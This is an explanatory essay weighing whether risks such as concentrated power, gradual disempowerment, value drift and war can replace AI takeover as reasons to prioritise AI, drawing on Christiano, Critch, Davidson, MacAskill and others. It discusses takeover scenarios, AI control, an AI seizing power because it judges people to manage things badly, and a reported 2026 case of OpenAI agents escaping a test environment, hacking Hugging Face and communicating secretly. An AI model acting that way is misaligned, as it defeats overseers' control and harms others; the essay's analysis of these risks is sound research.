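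Another reason for doubt is that someone else might take humanity's place, as MacAskill and Philip Trammell argue in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). If *Homo sapiens* were the only species to die out, they think it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation. If no intelligent life from Earth ever settled the stars, they put the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about even.

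If both chances are 50% and independent, the chance that nobody fills the gap is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing human extinction is worth a quarter of what it would be if the universe stayed empty. MacAskill also uses a 75% reduction as an example. If the replacements would be only half as good as humanity, the reduction is 37.5%. If they would be much better, human extinction could improve the far future, though it would still be a catastrophe for the people who died.

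There is little biological evidence about how likely evolution is to produce another species that builds up knowledge over generations as people do. There seems to be plenty of time for it, since the ancestors of humans and dolphins separated roughly 100 million years ago and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more. But elephants, crows, apes and dolphins are already clever, and none of them builds up knowledge this way, so it may take a lot of luck for such a species to evolve. The fact that it happened once doesn't help much in estimating the odds, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it happened. The estimate for aliens is even more of a guess, because there are no known examples.

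Someone could doubt both estimates and still accept the main point, which is that extinction isn't permanent by definition. Its effect on the far future, like that of a coup, depends on what happens next. This is easier to predict after extinction, because there would be no politics to account for.

A pandemic that killed everyone might leave the world to other animals, but an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. It might kill everyone, or it might leave some people alive, since keeping them would take only a tiny fraction of its resources. Either way, there would still be a civilisation, so the usual argument for preventing extinction, that some civilisation is better than none, gives no long-run reason to prevent a takeover. Someone who wants to prevent one for the sake of the far future has to believe that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one.

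Most people believe that an AI civilisation would be worse than a human one, and they may well be right. But this is a prediction about the quality of an inhabited future, and the washing-out argument was supposed to rule out such predictions. MacAskill asks why someone should feel able to compare an AI civilisation with a human one but not a world under American control with a world under Chinese control. A reasonable answer is that two human governments have far more in common with each other than either has with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. He replies that human futures may still differ enormously in value. Even if they don't, someone who gives this answer has accepted that an event short of extinction can make the far future predictably worse, and is arguing only about which events do so.

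In 2026 MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that something would happen by 2100 to stop life that originated on Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully changed the long-term value of that life's civilisation at more than 50%. The first estimate is so low partly because he counts AI as life that originated on Earth, so it doesn't mean he thinks an AI takeover is unlikely. He added that the second estimate would be lower if it covered only changes whose effects people could predict, but he didn't think it would fall enough to alter his conclusion.

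The two numbers measure different things, because an empty future loses everything while a "meaningful" change might be small. In expectation, a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as a 50% chance of losing 2% of the future's value. If only a tenth of the meaningful changes were predictable, those changes would each have to reduce the future's value by 20% to matter as much. Locking in a sadistic dictator would easily do that. A somewhat worse way of sharing out the stars might not, unless MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a future can be rich, free and peaceful and still miss most of the value it could have had.

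## Whether AI that follows instructions would remove the other risks

AI systems that do exactly what somebody asked could still bring about a sadistic dictatorship or a careless division of the stars. Yet some people think obedient AI would prevent most lasting harms other than takeover, because people with capable and honest assistants would foresee a bad future and avoid it. If they are right, gradual disempowerment would happen only if alignment failed, so it is mostly part of the accident problem. Otherwise, it could happen even after every developer had solved alignment.

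### Aligned with whom?

Suppose a factory owner asks an AI for the cheapest legal way to get rid of used solvent. His country lets him pour it into a river that supplies drinking water to a town across the border. An AI aligned with its user plans the dumping. An AI aligned with its developer's rules refuses if the rules forbid serious harm to outsiders, but helps if they forbid only crimes. An AI aligned with humanity's interests takes the townspeople into account, whatever the owner and the developer say.

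Developers train commercial chatbots to be helpful and honest, which mainly serves the user, and also to be harmless, which can mean refusing what the user wants. Nobody has built an AI aligned with humanity's interests. It isn't clear what would count as one, because people want different things and someone would have to decide between them.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the group whose goals an AI should share its *alignment target*. They point out that if this group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, the AI would not ignore any of them. Such an AI would almost certainly protect people from gradual disempowerment, but that is nearly true by definition. The real disagreement is about AI that serves its user or follows its developer's rules, which developers are much closer to building.

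### The case that obedient assistants are enough

In some board games, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no winning strategy, without working out how to play well. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move, which never hurts in these games, and then use that strategy.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applied this idea to the long-run future. The assumption is that people could match whatever an unaligned AI with similar resources did to gain *flexible* influence, which is influence they can use later for whatever they turn out to want.

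Christiano considers a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. He uses an argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. If the people split into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources and each as good at gaining influence as the AI, all 100 parties are in the same position. By symmetry, each should expect to end up with 1% of the influence, so humanity should expect to keep 99%.

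Alignment would make the groups as capable as the unaligned AI. For example, someone who knows nothing about investing could ask an aligned assistant to invest for them, and it could use the same methods an unaligned AI would use for itself.

In 2021, Christiano used similar reasoning against Critch's story of automated companies that eventually use up the oxygen. He asked at what point an AI chief executive that served its shareholders would do that. He argued that if oxygen were running out, the AI would work as hard to secure it for the shareholders as to secure electricity for the factories. It would also explain the problem to the board, since the disaster would harm the company's owners as much as everyone else.

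Christiano thought that looking after people would weaken a company's or a country's competitive position very little. He estimated that if the average saver puts aside 99% of their income and one group puts aside only 95%, the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the share would fall by closer to a third, which strengthens his argument. Either way, the group would spend 5% of its income on itself, five times the average share.

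Carl Shulman, who joined the discussion, put more weight on governments. A few powers control much of the world economy, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than human extinction. A truthful AI adviser would warn each leader that they were about to die along with everyone else. Shulman therefore compared the problem to avoiding nuclear war rather than to cutting carbon emissions. He allowed for an exception if AI lets tiny firms or countries match the great powers before those powers can stop them.

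This argument is a strong reply to scenarios in which everyone dies. It is weaker against scenarios in which people stay rich but lose their influence, because the leaders who were warned might expect to benefit from that outcome.

### Where honest help could fall short

Christiano wants AI to be *corrigible*, which roughly means that it lets people correct it and stays under their control. The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, argued that this would put such an AI at a disadvantage because people are bad at planning for the long term. An AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will gain less influence than an unaligned AI that doesn't, especially if the unaligned AI sets out to exploit those mistakes.

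Christiano replied that he was imagining a user who tells the AI something like "make me money and keep me in control of it" and leaves the details to the AI, rather than one who tells it to start a car company. Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on two different ideas of such an AI. One carries out only small requests, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday, and is fairly easy to check but won't match a rival's long-term strategy. The other does match that strategy, but it acts on a guess about what its user would want after much more thought.

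Christiano answered that an even smarter AI would teach the assistant which resources are useful, so the user wouldn't have to know. That might work, but it depends on whether people can trust the smarter AI. He also accepted that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Critch's objection in 2021 was about competition. In his scenario, an AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act alone. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop first without falling behind its competitors.

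Christiano counts it as a central example of misalignment when an AI keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while moving further from what they really want. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and notes that a tiny shortfall can matter if it happens often enough. Suppose 99.99% of an AI's decisions are ones its owner would have approved of. The chance that it gets 10,000 in a row right is about 37%, and for 100,000 it is about 1 in 22,000. But a few wrong decisions need not be disastrous if someone notices and corrects them.

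Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how much work such correction takes. If a small team could check an AI in a couple of days, a board that skipped the check would be giving in to competition, as Critch says. But if the check took nearly as much work as training the AI, the technical problem of alignment would still be largely unsolved, as Christiano says.

Critch also described a case in which the danger comes from some of the people whom obedient AI serves. In one country, a group that cares only about efficiency builds companies run by AI that serves it faithfully. The country pulls ahead of its rival, which then lets a similar group flourish at home. Eventually these groups become more important than the two societies that tolerated them.

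Christiano asked why people who love power for its own sake would beat people who want a good society and invest just as hard. He also asked why American and Chinese makers of the same product, for example, would cooperate better than their governments do, when a firm that gave its secrets to a foreign competitor would lose business. Critch answered that automated companies would negotiate quickly and creatively. Christiano had the stronger case in this part of the argument, because Critch's answer doesn't explain why the companies would use this skill against their own owners.

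Honest AI advisers can also be wrong. In the "Flash War" story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two countries build systems that will answer any attack with total destruction, and a false alarm kills everyone. One participant in the discussion imagined loyal AI systems sincerely recommending such threats. Shulman answered that an AI capable enough for leaders to give it control of their nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast the danger. That is reassuring only if leaders wait for such an AI, and a government that fears falling behind might rely on a less capable one.

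The participants ended with very different estimates. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that a race between cultures to give up control of their technology would cause extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single AI would take over the world. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment with individual users would remove most of the danger.

### Two firms with honest advisers

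A small example shows how two companies could both get good advice and both regret the result. Each has to decide whether to keep people in charge or automate fully. The table gives the yearly profit, in millions, of the company making the choice.

| | Its rival keeps people in charge | Its rival automates fully |
|---|---|---|
| **It keeps people in charge** | 10 | 4 |
| **It automates fully** | 14 | 9 |

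When each board asks its AI adviser what will happen, the adviser correctly predicts that both companies will automate and that each company's profit will fall from 10 to 9. It still recommends automating, because that earns 14 instead of 10 if the rival holds back, and 9 instead of 4 if the rival automates. Neither adviser has lied, made a mistake or pursued a goal of its own.

The advisers can do better if they can arrange a deal. Each company would gain 1 if both kept people in charge, but a promise isn't enough, since either could gain 4 by breaking it. A fine of more than 4 would remove that temptation, and a fine of more than 5 would make it best to keep people in charge whatever the rival did. If inspectors caught only half of all breaches, that second threshold would rise to 10.

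The companies might keep the deal without fines if they expected to face the same choice every year. Suppose each will automate permanently once the other has. Breaking the deal then earns an extra 4 this year and costs 1 in every later year. A company will keep its word if it cares about each year's profit at least 80% as much as the previous year's, because 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on adds up to 4. Most companies are more patient than that. But if a year's head start were enough to put the rival out of business, the rival couldn't punish the cheat in later years, and even a patient company would have reason to break the deal.

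Either kind of agreement depends on knowing whether the other side has kept it, and AI might help with that. One commenter on the LessWrong essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* proposed that people let each other's AI scan their computers for dangerous weapons work and report nothing else. Similarly, each company could let its rival's AI inspect how it makes decisions and report only whether people were still in charge. Critch hoped for technology of this general kind and saw contracts that computers carry out automatically as an early example.

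Competition law, which Critch mentions, could prevent rival companies from agreeing not to automate, since an agreement not to adopt a cheaper way of working would look a lot like a cartel. A private deal would also fail if another company could enter the market and automate. A government could solve both problems by setting the same rule for everyone in the country, but it would then face the same choice in competing with other countries. Shulman's point about the small number of great powers matters most here, because a deal among three or four governments is much easier to police than one among thousands of firms.

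### People with nothing to bargain with

Now suppose both companies would earn 11 if they both automated. Neither adviser would look for a deal, because both boards would be better off. The managers and workers who lost their jobs might be much worse off, but neither adviser works for them. Honest advice and good bargaining help people avoid a bad outcome only if those who would lose can take part in the bargain.

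The argument of Kulveit and colleagues applies most directly to this case. The strategy-stealing assumption implies that humanity could keep its share of influence, but Taylor's 99 groups could be 99 billionaires. Someone who lives on wages starts with almost no capital, so once nobody needs their work, even a perfectly loyal assistant can do little to improve their weak position. A ministry's AI would be aligned with the ministry, which might no longer need the country's citizens.

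Even people who own something may not be able to keep it. In the Future of Life Institute's *How humans could lose power without an AI takeover with David Duvenaud*, Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, discusses how property rights could erode and why aligning AI to humanity might become unpopular. For example, if people came to see AI systems as friends or fellow citizens, they might think it unjust to make them serve human owners. A government could then have wide public support for taking influence away from people, even if no AI had disobeyed anyone.

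While people still have votes and jobs, a loyal AI assistant could explain to each of them how a new law would affect their influence, and help them organise against it. Most people don't have this help now because they can't afford a lawyer or an economist. It would be much less useful once they had lost their power to strike and their votes had stopped mattering.

AI that follows instructions would therefore probably prevent the version of gradual disempowerment in which companies destroy the air that their own shareholders breathe. It would make the milder version less likely but not rule it out. To prevent the milder version, people would still have to act early on the warnings, and those who stood to lose would need bargaining power.

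### When obedience is the danger

An AI that follows instructions is also more useful to someone who wants to seize power, because they need a system that will carry out a plan of many steps without deviating from it. A badly misaligned AI would be no good for this, so solving alignment removes one obstacle to seizing power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this creates a trade-off, but they reject one argument for it. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that a completely aligned AI by definition does whatever its operators want, so it must make misuse easier. They reply that this depends on what the AI is aligned to, and that alignment comes in degrees. An AI might share people's goals well enough not to take over, yet be too unreliable to help with a long conspiracy. Another might be dangerous in itself but still obedient enough to help with one catastrophic attack.

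They also distinguish *static* from *dynamic* alignment. A statically aligned AI has goals that match its owner's current goals, whereas a dynamically aligned AI changes its goals whenever the owner's change. Plotters have to revise their plans constantly, so dynamic alignment would be much more useful to them. It would also be more useful to everyone else, because static alignment can turn into misalignment as soon as the owner changes their mind.

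Whether there is a trade-off in practice depends on the methods developers use. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer. In Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, another model compares the answers, guided by written principles. Both methods work for bad principles as well as good ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the researchers who introduced constitutional AI as conceding that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A third technique, *representation engineering*, changes the activity inside a model directly, and can make it less honest as easily as more honest.

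How dangerous this is depends on how much access people have to the model. Anyone who can type to a chatbot can try to persuade it to break its rules. Retraining it requires permission to fine-tune it, though a little fine-tuning may be enough to undo its safety training. Changing its internal activity requires a copy of the model. The trade-off is therefore worst when people control training or hold their own copy.

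Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour research that makes AI takeover less likely without helping people who plot to misuse AI. They don't recommend leaving AI misaligned. One option is to give systems goals with a definite end, such as finishing tonight's stocktake, because these give less reason to keep gathering power than a goal like maximising profit. They also favour making models harder to trick, and *AI control*, restrictions and monitoring designed to work even if a system is misaligned. But a company that could safely get work out of a misaligned AI could still choose harmful work for it, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think good governance is especially important.

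### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

If better alignment replaces some risk of AI takeover with some risk of human takeover, it matters which would be worse. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking human takeover would be worse. He calls the essay a rough research note and isn't confident in the conclusion.

He first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI, and thinks today's chatbots behave better than most people by human moral standards. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and selfishness often still benefits them. Developers reward chatbots for being kind and honest, and can watch them far more closely than society watches anyone.

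A person who took over the world would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and might enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI that took over wouldn't be typical either, because its training would plainly have gone wrong. Davidson argues that we can infer less about its values from this than it seems. Developers try both to make an AI accept human control and to give it good aims. A takeover would show that they had failed at the first, but they might have partly succeeded at the second. For instance, an AI could seize power because it cared about human welfare and thought that people were managing it badly.

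Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a person would, though a human ruler could avoid many of those mistakes by listening to AI advice.

His main doubt is about how developers will train future systems. They may do more of the training on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a computer scores the result. That could reward an AI mostly for finishing quickly and using resources well, and only a little for kindness. An AI with those drives might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth very little to anyone.

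In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a commenter posting as evhub thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because harder alignment makes AI takeover more likely and worsens the values of the AI that takes over. Another commenter noted that neural networks often learn something their trainers didn't intend, as when a system built to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. On this view, a powerful AI's mistaken goal might not be anything people would recognise, let alone approve of.

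The same critic thought that AI was much more likely to cause extinction. Hardly anyone wants every other person dead, since even tyrants usually want other people to love or fear them. A defender of Davidson replied that past tyrants needed other people's cooperation, and that a tyrant with absolute power might prefer AI companions who were funnier, more attractive and friendlier. The critic answered that survivors might one day recover their freedom, which extinction would make impossible. This seems a good reason to prefer a human ruler, unless the regime is secure enough to last forever or cruel enough to make survival worse than death.

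One commenter made a point that supports Davidson. Alignment work makes a difference mainly when an AI would otherwise have ended up almost aligned. The relevant comparison is therefore with a takeover by an almost aligned AI, which might keep some human values, rather than by the worst possible AI.

Even if a takeover by humans would be worse than one by AI, alignment may be well worth having, because aligned AI need not lead to a dictatorship. Suppose that a future with no takeover is worth 1, and that a misaligned AI would certainly take over and create a world worth 0.2. If a dictator's world would be worth 0, alignment is the better choice as long as the chance that it leads to dictatorship is below 80%. If the dictator were so cruel that the world would be worth −1, that chance would have to be below 40%. If a misaligned AI would take over only half the time, and the future would otherwise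 be free of takeovers, those limits would fall to 40% and 20%.

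## Whether the other risks can replace accidents as the reason to prioritise AI

Even if developers solve alignment, people will still have to worry about dictators. But that danger may not justify all the money and effort that accidents attracted. Someone who funded AI research instead of malaria treatment because of the accident argument, and no longer believes it, has to decide whether the other risks alone would have persuaded them.

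### How the arguments changed

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski published an analysis of the reasons people give for prioritising AI, based on work he did at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had relied on both misalignment and a sudden jump in one system's abilities.

Christiano and Katja Grace, who studies the pace of AI progress, made a case for concern about alignment that doesn't depend on the jump. They argued that if companies deployed misaligned AI throughout the economy, human values would gradually lose their influence. Bostrom's argument requires the leading AI to be far ahead of the next best, whereas theirs only requires AI systems to be far ahead of people, so it would apply even if there were a thousand evenly matched systems.

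A commenter on Adamczewski's work wasn't satisfied with the reply that people would correct the systems while they were still weak. The commenter argued that an early system might have visible faults that were hard to fix, yet be aligned well enough to be useful, so a company could go on selling it.

Other people dropped misalignment as well, and worried instead that someone would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode values. Adamczewski found that people had generally made these newer arguments in less detail, and he thought the harms were rarely existential in scale. The same commenter noted that it wasn't clear why these arguments applied to AI in particular rather than to any important technology.

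The complaint about detail is out of date. Since 2019, Kulveit, Davidson, MacAskill and their co-authors have explained at length how people could lose influence, how a coup could work and how a regime could last. But the doubts about scale and AI's special role are still serious.

People can put less weight on an argument without rejecting it. Another commenter thought that many people who worried about the jump had always considered it less than 50% likely. Someone who once gave it a 10% chance and now gives it 3% can reasonably move some effort to other dangers without having made a mistake either time.

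### What surveys and polls have found

In August 2020, researchers asked 135 people working on AI safety and governance to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. Seventy-five replied. The scenarios were Bostrom's, the slow and sudden versions of *What failure looks like*, war, misuse, and anything else.

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. (The median of a total can be higher than the separate medians added together.)

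Although the medians were similar, few individual experts thought all five scenarios were about equally likely. About three-quarters gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one expert. The experts also weren't confident, with a median confidence rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

The researchers also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for Bostrom's scenario since entering the field. Respondents might have decided that something else would probably happen first, so this doesn't show that they came to find a sudden jump less plausible.

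Answers that assume a catastrophe also can't show how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose someone thinks there is an 8% chance of AI takeover and a 2% chance of some other AI catastrophe, so the other catastrophes make up a fifth of the total. If this person later cuts the takeover estimate to 2%, the others make up half of the total, although they are no more likely than before. Whether they can replace accidents as the reason to prioritise AI depends on their 2% probability, not on their share of the total.

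In a later and larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues instead asked 2,778 AI researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. More than half thought that each of six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worse inequality. So many researchers worry about harms that don't require a takeover, but someone can be extremely concerned about false information without thinking that it will matter in a million years.

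In February 2026 MacAskill polled attendees of the Existential Security Summit. He asked them which of nine areas they would assign a very capable person to. Concentration of human power through AI came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. AI's effect on how people reason and make decisions tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth.

Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of those at the meeting. His question was where one more person would do the most good, which depends on how many people already work in each area. He estimates that the communities concerned put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into preventing concentrated power. Someone could therefore think misaligned AI is the greater danger and still want the next person to work on preventing coups. Because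 misaligned AI came second, the poll is better evidence that these people have added a new reason to worry about AI than that they have replaced the old one.

Longtermists who now give more weight to concentrated power point to three changes in the world. First, alignment looks more promising to them, because today's models can work out what people want from a vague request. Second, the pace of AI progress matters. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize control of it, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt, but a few years might be enough time to plot and too little for governments to respond. Third, the American federal government is more hostile to safety laws, and less respectful of the separation of powers, than they had expected.

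Events have weakened the claim about alignment by showing that models can understand people's wishes without acting on them. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) describes how a group of OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

### Justification drift

People may also have changed their emphasis for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The upheaval on OpenAI's board made struggles over AI vivid. Warnings about tyranny win more allies than warnings about extinction, so campaigners have an incentive to stress them. These reasons don't make the danger of tyranny any smaller, but they do make the idea's popularity weaker evidence for it.

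Garfinkel compared justification drift, in which people keep a conclusion while their reasons for it change, to a dashboard warning light. Suppose a man buys a boat to go fishing. He never fishes, so he says he keeps it for the sea air, and when he stops sailing he calls it an investment. Each reason might be good, but he seems to have decided to keep the boat whatever happens.

Garfinkel thought people who prioritise AI were especially prone to this. AI is fun to talk about, and interest in it had become part of their community's culture. Sceptical experts seldom took the time to write detailed criticisms, and nobody can check a prediction about the far future.

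The case for AI safety may also have changed for innocent reasons. Richard Ngo, who has written about the change, discussed three possibilities with an early advocate of AI safety. New people might have joined because of the original arguments, come to disagree with them and developed their own. Some early advocates might have changed their minds. Or people might have misunderstood the early advocates, so that only the emphasis had changed. Ngo thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. The advocate replied that even an important field would see some of both. They eventually agreed that someone who finds more of this than expected should become slightly less confident.

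Another participant thought the evidence had changed, because AI's successes at narrow tasks suggested that engineers could build a dangerous system piece by piece. The argument therefore no longer depended on a machine that improves itself. A commenter on Adamczewski's work suggested that the view of who belonged to the AI safety community had changed. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger was bad people using AI, but hardly anyone counted them as part of that community.

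These explanations are all plausible, and nobody can tell from the history alone how much each contributed. Looking at what people do next is more useful. If someone says they now fear coups more than accidents but carries on with the same alignment research, the new reason probably isn't guiding them, since alignment can make a coup easier. It would be more reassuring if they started working on audits for hidden loyalties or on laws about military AI, or if some people who lost faith in the accident argument left the field.

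### Five tests for a replacement

The accident argument, if it is sound, gives a longtermist everything needed to prioritise AI. A replacement would have to do the same, so it has to pass five tests:

- *Scale*: the harm would destroy a large share of the future's value.
- *Persistence*: the harm would last, instead of washing out.
- *Foreseeable direction*: people can tell in advance which outcomes would be better.
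- *Dependence on AI*: AI changes the risk enough that people should work on AI, and not just on the risk in general.
- *Room for useful action*: more effort would make the harm less likely or less severe.

Doing well on the other tests can't make up for failing one, because the factors multiply. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an accident that would destroy everything of value for ever. A research programme that cut this risk by a tenth would save 0.5% of the future's expected value. Suppose there is also a 5% chance of a coup that would halve the future's value if the regime lasted, but only a 20% chance that it would last. Cutting that risk by a tenth would save 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.05%, a tenth as much.

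Poor foresight quickly reduces the expected benefit. If someone is 60% confident that their work will help and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm, its expected benefit is a fifth (0.6 − 0.4) of what it would be if they were certain it would help.

But it may be much easier to cut the risk of a coup by a tenth, because far fewer people have tried. If MacAskill is right about how unevenly people have divided their effort, that could make up for most or all of a tenfold difference.

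The table applies the tests to four risks.

| | Scale | Persistence | Foreseeable direction | Dependence on AI | Room for useful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradual disempowerment** | Very large if people can't meet basic needs; disputed if they stay rich | Plausible, but less secure if AI is obedient | Fairly clear | Strong | Some early measures, but no full plan |
| **Concentrated power** | Very large under a cruel or closed-minded ruler | Possible with AI enforcement, but unproven | Clear for preventing tyranny, poor for designing a permanent constitution | Strong | Good: legal limits, audits, shared access |
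| **Value drift** | Depends on how narrow the target is | Only if the new values lock in | Poor | Partial: AI could speed it up and redirect it | Little that is safe |
| **War between great powers** | Usually recoverable; very large if it kills nearly everyone or decides who rules for good | Poor, except in those cases | Clear for the immediate harm, poor for the far future | Partial | Considerable, but mostly ordinary diplomacy |

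Of the other risks, concentrated power is the strongest candidate to replace accidents as the reason to prioritise AI. Past tyrants needed soldiers and officials, and they eventually died. AI could remove both limits, which would make tyranny a substantially different danger. The weakest part of the case is the claim that an AI-enforced regime would last, since nobody has good evidence that it would keep becoming less likely to fall as it aged.

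Gradual disempowerment depends on AI even more clearly, because only a machine that can do nearly all work could make people unnecessary. But there is no plan for preventing it, as Kulveit and colleagues admit. That is a reason to pay some people to look for a plan, but a poor reason to move most of the money to this risk before they find one.

Value drift is a poor replacement for accidents, because it isn't clear that preserving today's values, or giving someone the power to stop all drift, would be an improvement. Someone who wants to reduce harmful drift would do better to prevent a few people from controlling everyone else's values, which is also a way to prevent concentrated power.

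Most of what prevents war has little to do with AI, so someone mainly concerned about war would probably work on diplomacy or nuclear weapons first. But expertise in AI is essential for some problems, such as automated escalation and checking what a rival's military AI will do.

Another risk can replace accidents as the reason to prioritise AI even if work on it isn't certain to improve the far future, because no other work is certain to do so either. Even in 2018, Garfinkel was fairly optimistic about AI safety and governance despite his doubts. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of a long-term effect, and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on these problems with the very long term in mind. By that standard, concentrated power is probably a good enough reason to keep AI among a longtermist's priorities, but it doesn't justify giving AI the same share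 of effort that a 50% risk of takeover would.

### Why someone doubts the accident argument

Whether the other risks still justify concern also depends on what was wrong with the accident argument. They mostly do if the mistake was to expect a sudden jump in capabilities or misaligned AI. But if the mistake was to expect AI powerful enough to replace people, the arguments for worrying about concentrated power and gradual disempowerment mostly fail too.

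Some reasons for optimism about accidents also apply to other risks. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expects breakthroughs to spread so quickly through the industry that no single actor will keep a decisive lead. If he is right, a misaligned system would struggle to take over, and so would a company that relied on exclusive access to its best models, though this would be less of an obstacle for a president who already commands the army.

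The study found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk rarely disagreed over values or present facts. About two-thirds of their underlying disagreements were over causes and forecasts. Guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample, but the finding suggests that evidence could change some minds, possibly about several risks at once.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the accident argument but still worry about AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because their owners had to redesign buildings, jobs and training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades too, even if the technology improves quickly.

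They also think organisations will test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. Deception is a harder case, but they treat it as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch deception.

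They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observation is much less likely to settle the chance of a nuclear war.

Distinguishing speculative risks from others is useful, but it doesn't show that speculative risks deserve a low priority. If an asteroid might be heading for Earth, people have a strong reason to measure its path at once, and perhaps to start preparing before the results arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to putting such risks in a separate category and then neglecting them. It also disputes the claim that people can control AI well enough without aligning it.

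The attack on Hugging Face is mixed evidence. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), the agents had been communicating secretly through message boards. They did damage before anyone had trusted them with an important job, so testing was itself dangerous. But people found out, and the failure fell far short of a takeover, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

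Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is normal technology, people should worry more about systemic harms than about takeover. These harms include job losses, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker press and concentrated power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider them extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, and compare them with the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their argument doesn't count against laws on present harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

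Their view therefore provides a replacement reason to care about AI, but not a longtermist reason to prioritise it. Harms that later generations can repair are not persistent enough to provide one. They can still matter enormously to billions of people alive today, which would make AI one of several large public problems.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and an illegal coup might depend on it. Their judgement that systemic harms are unlikely to be existential is therefore least reliable for the risk from automated armies, which has one of the strongest cases for replacing accidents as the reason to prioritise AI.

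### Which policies would change

Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would still support much of what people worried about takeover want. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold this view, list transparency rules, whistleblower protections, incident reporting, early-warning systems and more research on risks, all of which help whether or not that view is right.

The two views conflict over who should have powerful AI. *Nonproliferation* means limiting how many people can get it, for instance by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. *Resilience* means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, for example, a government could try to keep it away from criminals, or it could give it to hospitals so they can find and fix flaws in their own systems first. Every extra copy adds to the danger if such models might escape control,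 but if the main danger is people who abuse power, it is more dangerous for only two companies to have the model than for many to have it.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, and strictly apply the test of whether a risk depends on AI. They argue that AI doesn't make bioterrorism an "AI risk" any more than the internet made it an internet risk, since the best defence is still to restrict dangerous materials and equipment. Their argument is persuasive as long as AI mostly supplies information people could find elsewhere, but it would be less so if AI let many more people make a weapon from materials that nobody can restrict.

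In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the "AI as normal technology" account of slow changes in the labour market but did not share its proponents' confidence about safety. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) had already said that someone could consistently hold this position, because the view's arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate.

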